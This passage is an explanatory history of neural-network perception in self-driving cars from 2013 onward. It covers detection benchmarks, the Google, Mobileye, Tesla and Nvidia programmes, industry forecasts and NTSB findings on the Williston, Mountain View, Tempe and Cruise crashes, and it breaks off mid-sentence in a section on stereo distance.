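Highways are simpler than city streets, with clear markings and no pedestrians. For *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning on Highway Driving* (2015), Huval, Wang and colleagues at Stanford drove an Infiniti sedan around the San Francisco Bay Area on 14 days between April and June. Paid online workers drew 140,000 boxes around vehicles in about 17,000 images. The group matched these boxes to readings from the car's radar, which gave the distance and relative speed of each vehicle.

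Lane markings were easier to label in bulk because they don't move. The group built a lidar map of each road and picked out the reflective paint on either side of the car's path. It shifted those two lines sideways one lane width at a time to estimate the other lanes, and human annotators corrected exceptions such as merges. This produced lane labels for more than 616,000 images, including some where traffic hid the paint.

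Huval and colleagues started from AlexNet and replaced its fully connected layers with equivalent convolutional ones, so the network could produce a grid of answers for a larger image in one pass. In OverFeat, an earlier detector of this type, each output covered a large part of the image but could draw only one box. If two cars were in view, the box that minimised the expected error lay between them, where there was no car. Huval and colleagues pointed out that this could trigger emergency braking. They made each output responsible for a tile of only 4 by 4 pixels and trained it to respond only near the middle of a vehicle. The network also learned from radar labels to estimate each vehicle's distance using a single camera image.

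The network ran at 44 images a second on a desktop graphics card but only 2.5 on a mobile chip. At the slower rate, a car doing 110 km/h moves 12 metres between images. The network made no errors of more than half a metre in locating the boundaries of the car's own lane up to 50 metres ahead. Beyond 65 metres it began to miss many markings, mainly because the paint was too thin to show up at the camera's resolution. The most concerning false alarms for vehicles came from overpasses and patches of shade. The network had trained only on the backs of cars going the same way, so it often missed traffic across the central barrier.

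The vehicle test covered an hour and a half of video from one day, too little to show how the network would perform in rain or darkness. The group evaluated the detections in each image separately, without tracking vehicles over time, so the results probably understate what a complete system could have done.

### KITTI

By 2015 researchers mostly compared street detectors on KITTI, a set of recordings made in and around Karlsruhe by a car with cameras and a roof lidar. Research institutes in Karlsruhe and Chicago had released it in 2012. A detected car must have an overlap of at least 0.7 to count as correct, so a box like the one in the worked example would fail. The threshold for pedestrians and cyclists is 0.5.

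On the middle of KITTI's three difficulty levels, a deformable part model scored about 56% for cars, 39% for pedestrians and 28% for cyclists in the early rankings. Faster R-CNN reached about 82% for cars and 66% for pedestrians. By 2016 the best networks scored close to 90% for cars and a little above 70% for pedestrians and cyclists, though some took two seconds or more per image. Pedestrians and cyclists remained harder to find, even with a looser overlap rule than for cars, because they are narrower and change shape as they move.

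Some progress came from adapting general detectors to small, distant objects. The last feature map in Faster R-CNN has one position for every 16 pixels of the image in each direction, so a pedestrian 30 pixels tall spans about two positions. *Shallow Networks for High-Accuracy Road Object-Detection* (2016) describes a version that takes features from an earlier layer, with one position for every 8 pixels, and divides each region into a finer grid.

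### Labelling every pixel

Boxes suit countable objects with definite outlines, such as cars and people, but are of little use for the road surface, a snowbank or a hedge. A box around a curving road would also include the pavement and the parked cars on the inside of the bend. Snow may hide the kerb and lane markings without forming an object, and a box around a tree with a branch over the lane would cover half the street. To identify which parts of the image the car can drive on, the perception system has to assign a category to every pixel, a task called semantic segmentation.

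Jonathan Long, Evan Shelhamer and Trevor Darrell of Berkeley showed in 2014 how to label every pixel with a classifier. Like the Stanford group, they replaced the classifier's fully connected layers with convolutional ones, so their fully convolutional network produced a coarse grid of scores for each category. Further layers enlarged this grid to the size of the image. Enlarging alone gave blurred outlines, because pooling had discarded exact positions, so the team added in scores from earlier, finer layers. The network labelled a whole image in a fraction of a second. It did not separate neighbouring objects of the same kind, so two pedestrians side by side became one patch of "person" pixels. A car still needed a detector to count and track them.

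Cityscapes, released in 2016, became the main test set for this task on the road. It has 5,000 street images from 50 cities, mostly in Germany. Each was labelled pixel by pixel, which took a person more than an hour and a half per image. Networks are again scored by overlap, here between the pixels a network assigns to a category and the pixels that belong to it, averaged over 19 categories. The fully convolutional network scored about 65% overall, with 97% on road surface and 91% on plants, but only about 50% on poles and on riders of bicycles and motorcycles. The makers avoided filming in heavy rain and snow, so a high score is not evidence that a network can find the edge of a snow-covered road.

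The PASCAL VOC contest ended in 2012, although researchers kept using its test sets for years. By 2023 the best entries had passed 95% for cars on KITTI and 85% on Cityscapes, which makes it hard to tell good systems apart. Some of the detectors have remained useful for longer than the tests. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still describes Faster R-CNN as a leading choice where accuracy matters most, and lists autonomous driving among its uses.

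## How self-driving programmes adopted the new networks, 2013 to 2016

In 2012 few companies worked on both self-driving cars and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In hindsight, Dmitri Dolgov thought Google was arguably the only one investing heavily in both. Google's car team could therefore ask colleagues for help with convolutional networks. Most carmakers bought their networks from the supplier Mobileye. The chip maker Nvidia trained a network that steered a car directly from camera images.

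### House numbers and pedestrians at Google

Google's first successful use of deep learning on street scenes was to read house numbers in Street View, its large collection of street-level photographs, so that it could place addresses on its maps. Sacha Arnoud, who ran the project before moving to Google's self-driving cars, said the system was working in 2012. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues explained how it worked in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013).

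Earlier programs found the house number, cut it into digits and read each digit separately. Google's network did all three steps at once. It estimated probabilities for how many digits there were and what each one was, then multiplied them to get the probability of the whole number. On Google's own Street View pictures it read 91% of numbers entirely correctly, while human operators managed about 98%. The team therefore kept only the answers with a high probability, which covered 89% of the pictures at 98% accuracy. Google extracted close to 100 million house numbers this way.

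A map can do without the other 11%, because most buildings appear in several photographs and people can read the hardest ones, but a car cannot ignore pedestrians it detects with low confidence. It also has to work at night, and Arnoud pointed out that it must process images on board because there is no time to send them to a data centre and back.

The car team worked with Google Brain, the company's deep learning research group, on recognising pedestrians. Waymo's *Google I/O Recap* (2018) states that they cut the error rate for pedestrian detection by a factor of 100 "within a matter of months". In the interview that Waymo published a year later, Dolgov placed the work around 2012 or 2013 and also gave a factor of about 100, but he described the task as pedestrian classification. Neither account gives the error rate before or after the work, the test images used or the rate of false alarms.

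Whether Google's claim of a hundredfold gain is plausible depends on which task it meant. If the lidar had already picked out an object and the network only had to judge whether it was a person, the job was far easier than searching a whole image. Published detection results from those years show far smaller gains. HOG missed 68% of pedestrians in the Caltech videos, so a hundredfold cut would have left a miss rate below 1%. One Google detector, described in *Pedestrian Detection with a Large-Field-Of-View Deep Network*, missed 36% and took 280 milliseconds per image, during which time a car at 50 km/h travels almost four metres. Its faster successor of 2015 missed 26%.

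The claimed hundredfold improvement may still have occurred in Google's internal tests, especially if the old classifier was weak. But the starting figure is unknown, so the claim does not show how many pedestrians the cars missed. Making a network fast enough for the car also took longer than a few months, since Arnoud dated the first one that met the car's limits to a paper from 2014.

### Mobileye's chips and Tesla's Autopilot

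Mobileye, an Israeli company, sells carmakers chips and software that interpret the view from a camera behind the windscreen. Its technology was already braking cars for pedestrians in 2010, before AlexNet. In *Computer vision, wearable computing and the future of transportation* (2015), his slides for a summer course, Mobileye's co-founder Amnon Shashua showed how ImageNet errors had fallen and set out what the networks could add.

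One use of the networks was to label every pixel in an image, which let the software mark out the road surface up to a kerb, barrier or guard rail. Mobileye called this semantic free space. Another use was to predict the car's path from the whole scene, not just the lane markings, so the car could keep going where the paint was worn or missing. Shashua also said the networks were difficult to use because they were very large, needed huge training sets and were not designed to run in real time.

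Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip could do about 115 billion multiply-adds a second by Shashua's figures. AlexNet needed 832 million to process one small crop of an image, so the chip could run it on about 138 crops a second if it did nothing else. It could run the 19-layer VGG on only about six. A camera image contains many such crops, so Mobileye needed networks that took much less computation than the contest winners.

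Tesla was the first big customer for Mobileye's networks. In October 2015 it released Autopilot, software that could steer within a lane, change lanes on highways and park. Fortune (2015) reported that Tesla had already shipped 60,000 cars with the necessary hardware and charged $2,500 to switch the feature on. Wccftech's *The Tesla AutoPilot* lists detecting free space, planning paths and detecting general objects among the networks' tasks, and calls this the first deep network deployed on the road. Given Google's earlier work, it was probably only the first in a car on sale.

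Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, and Tesla wrote at the time that the driver was "still responsible for, and ultimately in control of, the car" (quoted in GPS World). Other carmakers were slower. Mobileye shipped 4.4 million chips in 2015, but a Mobileye presentation (2018) still listed free space and path prediction among the new features that cars would gain that year.

Tesla and Mobileye ended their partnership in 2016, after the first fatal Autopilot crash became public. In October that year Tesla announced cars with eight cameras, 12 ultrasonic sensors, a forward radar and a computer more than 40 times as powerful as the old one, running a network that Tesla had developed itself. Fortune (2016) noted that the cars had no lidar, which Google and Ford were both using.

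### Nvidia's DAVE-2

Researchers trained most of these networks on graphics processors from Nvidia, which also sold a computer for cars called DRIVE PX. In 2015 Nvidia hired Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, who a decade earlier had worked on DAVE, a model car half a metre long that learned to steer from camera images. The car crashed about every 20 metres in cluttered surroundings. Their new system, DAVE-2, was meant for public roads and processed 30 images a second on DRIVE PX.

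Like ALVINN in 1989, DAVE-2 was an end-to-end network, which turned a camera image into a steering command without first listing objects or lane markings. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) explain in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* that they wanted to avoid hand-written rules about such things. The network took a strip of the camera image 200 pixels wide and 66 high. Its first layer rescaled the pixel values, and five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers then reduced them to a single number, the steering command. It had about 250,000 weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million.

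The network's output was 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the turn the car should make. Left turns are negative and right turns positive, so a left turn with a radius of 50 metres gives −0.02, and a straight road gives zero. If the network had predicted r itself, a straight road would have required an infinite output.

The training data came from about 72 hours of human driving, mostly in New Jersey, by day and night and in sun, rain, fog and snow. The team kept only footage of the driver staying in a lane, sampled it at ten images a second, and included extra images of bends so that the network would not just learn to go straight. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's steering value and the driver's.

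#### Teaching the car to recover

Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get back to it. A network trained only on these recordings makes a small error, reaches a position that was not in its training data, makes a larger error and drifts off the road. Pomerleau had met the same problem with ALVINN and added altered images of the road to the training data.

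Nvidia's team mounted left, centre and right cameras behind the windscreen. The left camera's image looks roughly like the centre camera's view if the car had drifted left. The team paired that image with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds, and did the same for the right camera. To simulate positions between the cameras, and views with the car pointing in the wrong direction, they warped the nearest camera's image as if all the ground were flat. The warping distorted cars, poles and trees but did little harm to training. When driving, the network used only the centre camera.

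Training images that showed the car pointing the wrong way turned out to be essential. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early trial in which a small wheeled robot left a bicycle path after a few tens of metres. Its training images had been shifted sideways but not rotated. Once the team added rotated images, the robot stayed on the path.

#### What "98% autonomous" meant

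Before a road test, the team ran each network in a simulator built from recorded drives. The simulator warped the recorded images to show what the camera would have seen had the network been steering. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, this counted as an intervention, and the simulator put the car back. The team assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds and defined

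autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 / elapsed seconds) × 100%.

Ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90%.

On the road, Nvidia's car steered itself 98% of the time on a typical drive from the company's office in Holmdel to the nearby town of Atlantic Highlands. The other 2% is 72 seconds an hour. Counting six seconds for each intervention, that is 12 interventions an hour, or one every five minutes. The 98% figure measured only steering and excluded lane changes and turns from one road to another.

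The car also drove ten miles (16 km) of the Garden State Parkway, a highway, without an intervention. This is weak evidence of reliability, because the team later reported that its early versions averaged about 10 km between interventions on that road. If interventions came at random, such a system would still complete ten miles without one about one time in five.

In early 2017 the car gave rides on a closed course in Las Vegas. The team had recorded its training data there in unusually rainy weather, and the car drove worse when the sun came out. It also failed to stay in its lane when workers changed the fences and banners around the course. Retraining on the spot fixed both problems, but the network had evidently learned to rely on things unrelated to the lane.

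By 2020 the average distance between interventions on highways had risen to about 500 km, still with one camera and no lidar, radar or map. Bojarski and colleagues had by then made the original design more complex. The network produced a path for a separate controller to follow, because a steering angle alone does not determine where a car goes on a banked or slippery road. They trained it to produce that path using lane edges marked by people, after paths copied from human drivers had led to poor driving.

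### DeepDriving

At Princeton University, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) looked for an approach between a full model of the scene and direct steering. In *DeepDriving*, they argued that a full model does unnecessary work, since most of the objects in it don't affect what the car should do. With direct steering, nearly identical images can come with different answers, because behind a slow car one driver may follow while others pass on the left or right. A network trained to minimise squared error tends towards the average of these answers, and averaging left and right would steer the car into the one ahead. DAVE-2 avoided the problem by training only on lane-keeping, and Muller still listed it as an open challenge in his lecture slides, *Deep Learning*.

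DeepDriving used AlexNet to estimate 13 numbers from each image. These were the car's angle to the road, its distances to the nearby lane markings, and its distances to the cars ahead in its own and adjacent lanes. A short hand-written program then set the steering and speed and decided when to change lanes. If the car did something odd, an engineer could check whether one of the 13 numbers was wrong, which nobody could do with DAVE-2.

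DeepDriving trained its network on 484,815 screenshots from 12 hours of human play in a racing video game, which supplied the correct distances. In the game, the system drove at up to 72 km/h without a collision. It judged the distance to other cars well up to 30 metres and less reliably beyond that. A network that steered directly from images followed an empty track easily but often hit the cars ahead in traffic. That network had been trained on only about 80,000 images, so the comparison favours DeepDriving.

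The group trained a new network to estimate distances in real images from the KITTI recordings. Its error in the distance ahead averaged 5.8 metres, the same as for a deformable part model whose boxes the group converted into distances. The network's estimates for actual cars were more accurate than the part model's, but it more often reported cars that weren't there. An average error of 5.8 metres is too large for following another car closely, and the group never tested the system on a real road.

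### People and money

Google and Intel helped fund DeepDriving, and Nvidia donated hardware. DeepDriving's first author, Chenyi Chen, later joined the Nvidia group working on steering. Several of the Stanford students behind the 2015 highway study later founded a company, Drive.ai. Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon's Boss team later led Google's car project.

In early 2015 the ride-hailing company Uber opened a research centre in Pittsburgh and hired about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre. In March 2016 General Motors bought Cruise, a three-year-old start-up in San Francisco, for more than $1 billion, according to news reports. A year later Intel agreed to buy Mobileye for about $15.3 billion. Mobileye's market value was $7.5 billion in 2015, according to Globes' *Mobileye moves closer to automated driving*.

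Of these deals, Intel's was the clearest investment in image recognition, since Mobileye's whole business was cameras. Uber was mainly hiring roboticists from the university whose car had won the Urban Challenge with lidar and radar.

### The forecasts of 2015 and 2016

Shashua's 2015 slides contain an unusually precise timetable, with a separate date for each step towards a driverless car. Tesla's timetable was bolder. Ferris (2016) reported in *All Tesla vehicles being produced now have full self-driving hardware* that Elon Musk said the company aimed to demonstrate a fully autonomous drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. The table compares these and other public forecasts from the time with what had happened by the date given.

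| Made in | By | Forecast | Outcome at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | His 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | Waymo ran a small taxi service near Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers |
| Summer 2015 | Amnon Shashua, Mobileye | Supervised cars take highway ramps by themselves by early 2016 | Not available; Tesla released this in October 2018 |
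| Summer 2015 | Amnon Shashua, Mobileye | Drivers need not stay alert, about 2018–2020 | No such car on sale; Honda leased the first 100 in 2021 |
| Summer 2015 | Amnon Shashua, Mobileye | Driverless cars without passengers, about 2020–2022 | Waymo already carried paying passengers in driverless cars near Phoenix |
| August 2016 | Ford | A car with no steering wheel in ride services in 2021 | Ford had none in service |
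| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | Human drivers provided nearly all; Lyft had sold its self-driving unit |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive |

Shashua was too optimistic about cars that people could buy. He was also too cautious about driverless cars, probably because Waymo limited its cars to a few well-mapped suburbs and so never had to solve driving in general. He expected the last step, a world of cars with no driver, between 2025 and 2030. Globes' *Mobileye Q4 results exceed expectations* reported that Mobileye's 2016 results listed five production programmes at Level 4. Roughly a decade after Shashua's forecast, the company was still preparing its own driverless taxis, according to Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo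 and Tesla*.

Tesla was wrong about both its hardware and its date for self-driving. The Drive reported that Musk called the new cars capable of "Level 5 autonomy", meaning that they lacked only software. In *All Tesla cars in production to now have full self-driving hardware*, Burgess (2016) expected that software in 2017. Tesla was still selling driver assistance at the end of that year, and it later had to replace the computers in those cars for customers who had paid for full self-driving.

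### How much was due to the networks

Google's cars had driven their ten long routes with lidar and maps before deep learning arrived. Carol Reiley, a co-founder of Drive.ai, wrote in MIT Technology Review (2016) that the project still relied on both in October 2016. Reiley added that cameras were the cheapest of a self-driving car's sensors but the least used, because detecting objects in images was hard. Drive.ai was selling deep learning as the solution, so Reiley had a reason to stress how little others had done with cameras. But Shashua had drawn a similar contrast a year earlier between Google, which stored a map and aligned the car to it, and Mobileye, which tried to understand the road afresh from camera images.

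The argument for the networks is that distances and a map alone aren't enough for a self-driving car. Arnoud said a driver-assistance system can do a lot by grouping whatever moves into blocks and not hitting them, but a car with nobody at the wheel needs more. Exhaust smoke from a pickup reflects laser pulses, for example, so a car that treats every reflection as an obstacle will brake for it. A human figure carried on the back of a truck is shaped like a pedestrian, and braking hard for it at 35 mph is dangerous. A school bus that has stopped to let children cross is the same size as a parked one, so the car has to use the bus's lights and stop sign to tell the difference.

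By 2018, a few months after it took the safety driver out, Waymo was using networks to avoid mistaking things like smoke or cargo for pedestrians. It had also built its own sensors and greatly expanded its simulated testing, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the progress came from the networks. Networks clearly weren't needed for the early demonstrations, but they were probably needed to remove the driver, because a car that regularly makes such mistakes can't be left to drive itself in traffic.

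Image recognition's contribution is easier to see in Tesla's cars, because Autopilot had radar to detect vehicles ahead but no lidar. It depended on the camera to find the edge of the road, and on the driver to notice when the camera's reading was wrong.

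## What crash investigations found about perception, 2016 to 2023

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the side of a lorry near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the crash and later several others involving automated driving. Its reports are especially useful for judging perception because the investigators worked from the cars' own logs.

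A car can hit an object because it never detected it, because it mislabelled it and so expected the wrong behaviour from it, or because the planning software failed to brake even though detection was good enough. These failures need different remedies. A better detector would help with a missed lorry, for example, but not with software that delays braking.

### Williston: a lorry crossing the road

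A lorry driver who should have given way turned left across a Tesla's side of a divided highway. The road was straight and a witness reported no sun glare. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found that each driver could have seen the other for up to 10.4 seconds. The Tesla was travelling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone and did not brake. Its log contains no sign that it detected the lorry, either as a moving vehicle or as a stationary object. Neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated.

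Tesla had not designed these systems for crossing traffic. They used a camera and radar to recognise slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. The cruise control could also brake for an object the camera could not classify as a vehicle, but only if the radar detected it too. The Stanford highway network of 2015 had a similar gap because it had trained only on the backs of cars. The images investigators recovered from the Tesla came from an earlier, unrelated event, so nobody knows how the lorry appeared in the camera's images or at what stage the software failed to recognise it.

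The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none said that the emergency braking in its cars up to the 2016 model year was designed to respond to crossing vehicles. On a test track, a Tesla and a Mercedes avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither responded effectively to a car crossing its path. NHTSA closed its inquiry, which covered 43,781 Teslas, without finding a defect.

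That was a reasonable verdict on the braking system, which worked as designed. Tesla's choice of where to allow Autopilot is harder to defend. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was for highways with entry and exit ramps, where no lorry can turn across the road. But the software ran on any road with adequate lane markings, and on this one it allowed speeds of up to 90 mph.

In March 2019 a Model 3 on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway at about 11 mph in Delray Beach, Florida. The trailer sheared off the car's roof, as at Williston, and the driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes the crash. By then Tesla had replaced Mobileye's technology with its own cameras and neural network.

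### Mountain View: a lane that was not a lane

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X on Autopilot was following another car down a freeway in Mountain View, California. An exit lane split off to the left ahead. Painted lines marked a widening triangle of empty road between the exit lane and the freeway, and the triangle ended at a concrete barrier.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash. Autopilot steered left into the triangle 5.9 seconds before impact. Two seconds later the car was in the middle of it and no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it sped up from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. It hit the barrier at 71 mph without braking or warning the driver, who died.

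The first of two perception failures in this crash was that the software treated a triangle of empty tarmac beside the car's lane as a lane. The line between the car's lane and the triangle had worn away along its first half, while the line on the far side of the triangle was clear. A person could easily see the lines, but Tesla's engineers thought the software had either briefly lost the lane or followed the clearer line. Low sun was shining towards the camera, and the investigators could not tell whether it mattered, though poor visibility has been a factor in some later Tesla crashes.

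Autopilot had probably made the same mistake before. The car's log recorded it steering left at what appeared to be the same place on 27 February and again on 19 March. Both times the driver corrected it within two seconds, and he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost made him hit the barrier. A lane detector that performs well on average over thousands of roads can still fail repeatedly on one stretch of worn paint.

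Second, the car did not detect the barrier, or at least did not respond to it. As at Williston, the system was not designed for this situation. NHTSA's tests of collision warning and emergency braking used only vehicle-shaped targets, at speeds of up to 45 mph.

Tesla had already released an update meant to improve the recognition of faded lane markings. It tried 13 times to send the update to this car in the nine days before the crash, but the car's connection was too poor. The NTSB could not say whether the update would have prevented the crash.

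In June 2018 Tesla added a feature that uses the cameras to estimate how far ahead the road is clear, and brakes hard as the car nears the end of that space. It resembles the free-space detection that Mobileye was working on in 2015. It suits barriers well because the software does not have to identify the obstacle. Tesla intended it mainly to warn drivers and make crashes less severe, not to prevent every crash at highway speed.

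In a crash in Culver City, California, two months before the Mountain View crash, the car detected the obstacle too late. A Tesla on Autopilot was following a car that changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine. With the lane apparently clear, the Tesla accelerated and hit the fire engine at 31 mph. Its collision warning sounded only half a second before impact, and its emergency braking did not activate.

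### Tempe: 5.6 seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, five days before the Mountain View crash, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a converted Volvo that combined readings from lidar, radar and cameras (KPBS, 2019). It was driving itself, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The way Uber's software predicted movement helps explain why the car did not stop, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes it in detail.

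The software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and made assumptions about its movement based on the label. For instance, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would probably continue along it, and that anything labelled "other" was standing still. It combined these assumptions with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. If the label changed, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new.

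| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
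| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but before the last second and a half the software did not predict that she would be in the car's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it was not programmed to predict that pedestrians would cross away from a marked crossing. It could have predicted her crossing only from her movement, and only if her label had stayed the same for long enough.

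Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told investigators that they regularly encountered people crossing outside marked crosswalks. Uber had trained them for this.

#### Why a better image score would not have been enough

Tests such as ImageNet and the Caltech pedestrian videos score each image separately. A classifier that labeled an object ten times a second and got 95% of the labels right, an excellent score, would make about three mistakes in the 56 labels it produced over 5.6 seconds. Each isolated mistake changes the label twice, to the wrong one and back. Software that worked like Uber's would therefore discard the object's history about six times, or roughly once a second, and might never build up enough of a track to show that a person was crossing.

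A perfect classifier might have saved Herzberg, because the software could then have predicted her path from her measured speed. Even with the same labels, keeping her earlier positions might also have saved her, because they showed her moving towards the car's lane.

Radar also provided information earlier than image recognition did. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact, more than three seconds after the radar first detected her.

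#### The one-second delay

The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second in such cases, so that it could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over. The company was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no hazard. The software did not alert the safety driver when the delay began.

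After that second, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the crash completely. Because it would not, the car sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The safety driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was going 39 mph.

Judging by the logged speeds, the car had about 22 metres left when the delay began. To stop in that distance, it had to slow by about 8.4 metres per second squared. Uber's limit was 7, although police tests showed that the car could manage about 9 on that road. Braking at Uber's limit immediately would still have cut the impact speed to roughly 17 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to engage. The software could not brake that hard immediately, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and reaching the maximum took 1.4 seconds.

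The Volvo came with its own emergency braking for pedestrians, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, and its standard system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, reproduced the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or slowed down a great deal. Ordinary driver-assistance technology already on sale would probably have done better than Uber's more elaborate system.

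Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, its software kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the severity of a crash, and left Volvo's system switched on. In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because several things had changed at once, it is unclear from the simulation which change mattered most. Uber also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph.

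### San Francisco: a collision in the wrong place

By 2023 Cruise, owned by General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked too late to make much difference and ran her over. It stopped, then drove towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching more than 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

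Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and published their findings in January 2024. Exponent found that just before the impact, most of the woman's body was hidden from the lidars that the car used to judge collisions, which detected little more than a raised leg pointing towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, when she was in front of it, and recorded a side collision. Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after a side collision, which is reasonable if another car has scraped its door.

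The car then failed to recognize that the woman was underneath it. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. A human driver would also have remembered that someone had been in front of the car a moment earlier. Cruise's software, like Uber's, lost track of a pedestrian when her recent movements were important.

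California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks later. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay put after a similar collision. Waymo has since recalled its own software several times over other faults. Quinn Emanuel also criticised Cruise's managers for not telling regulators plainly about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

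### What the crashes have in common

Each car met something that its designers had left out or handled with a rule meant for other situations: a lorry side-on, a barrier, a pedestrian crossing the road away from a marked crossing, or a person under the car. In each case the software kept the car moving. The Tesla at Mountain View sped up because it detected nothing ahead, Uber's software treated unknown objects as harmless unless they were directly in the way, and Cruise's car drove to the kerb with the person still underneath.

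Uber said it used the one-second delay to limit false alarms. Tesla's requirement that both camera and radar detect an unidentified object before the car braked for it had the same effect, whether or not that was its purpose. A car that brakes unnecessarily is also dangerous, so designers cannot simply make the system more sensitive. They can improve perception to reduce both false alarms and missed hazards, or they can accept more missed hazards and rely on a person to catch them, as Tesla and Uber did.

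### Why the human supervisors did not step in

All three drivers had time to act. At Williston, the driver had up to ten seconds. At Mountain View, the driver had a clear view of the barrier for the several seconds the car was inside the painted triangle. At Tempe, the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

According to the logs, the drivers did little to supervise the cars. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the Williston driver's last trip, and the car detected hands on the steering wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The Mountain View driver had a game open on his phone. Uber's safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact.

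Investigators named the three drivers' inattention among the causes, but they also cited decades of research, in settings from air traffic control to shipping, which found that people are poor at watching an automated system for rare failures. People notice failures less often when the system seldom fails, so improving perception can make the supervisor less reliable, unless perception becomes good enough to need no supervisor. Uber's safety driver had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

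Uber had made the problem worse by cutting the number of people in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash, while other companies such as Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). The car had a camera pointing at the driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings. In the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 safety drivers breaking the rule against using phones. After the crash, Uber went back to two people and installed a system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

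Tesla judged attention by whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. The NTSB called this a poor substitute for checking where the driver was looking, since a person can rest a hand on the wheel without watching the road. In 2017 the agency asked Tesla and five other carmakers to find a better method, and by early 2020 Tesla was the only one that had not formally replied. Tesla did shorten the time before the first warning, which had been up to three minutes without hands on the wheel at the time of the Mountain View crash. After an update in June 2018, the limit was 60 seconds at 25 mph and 10 seconds at 90 mph. A car doing 90 mph travels a quarter of a mile in 10 seconds, and the NTSB thought the new limits were still too long to prevent most crashes.

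## Judging distance with cameras, lidar and radar, 2016 to 2026

The radar on Uber's car at Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg well before the camera showed her, and measured her distance. Since 2016 researchers have built much better networks for locating objects in three dimensions, using cameras alone, lidar, radar or a combination. Carmakers still disagree about which sensors a car needs, and Tesla began moving to cameras alone in 2021.

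### Why distance is hard for a camera

A camera records the direction light came from, but not how far it travelled. Two cameras side by side can recover the distance, because a nearby object shifts further between the two pictures than a distant one does. Engineers call this shift the disparity and measure it in pixels. If the cameras are b metres apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an object with a disparity of d pixels is at a distance of

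Z = f × b / d.

A distant object has a small disparity, so a small mistake in measuring it makes a large difference to Z. For small mistakes,

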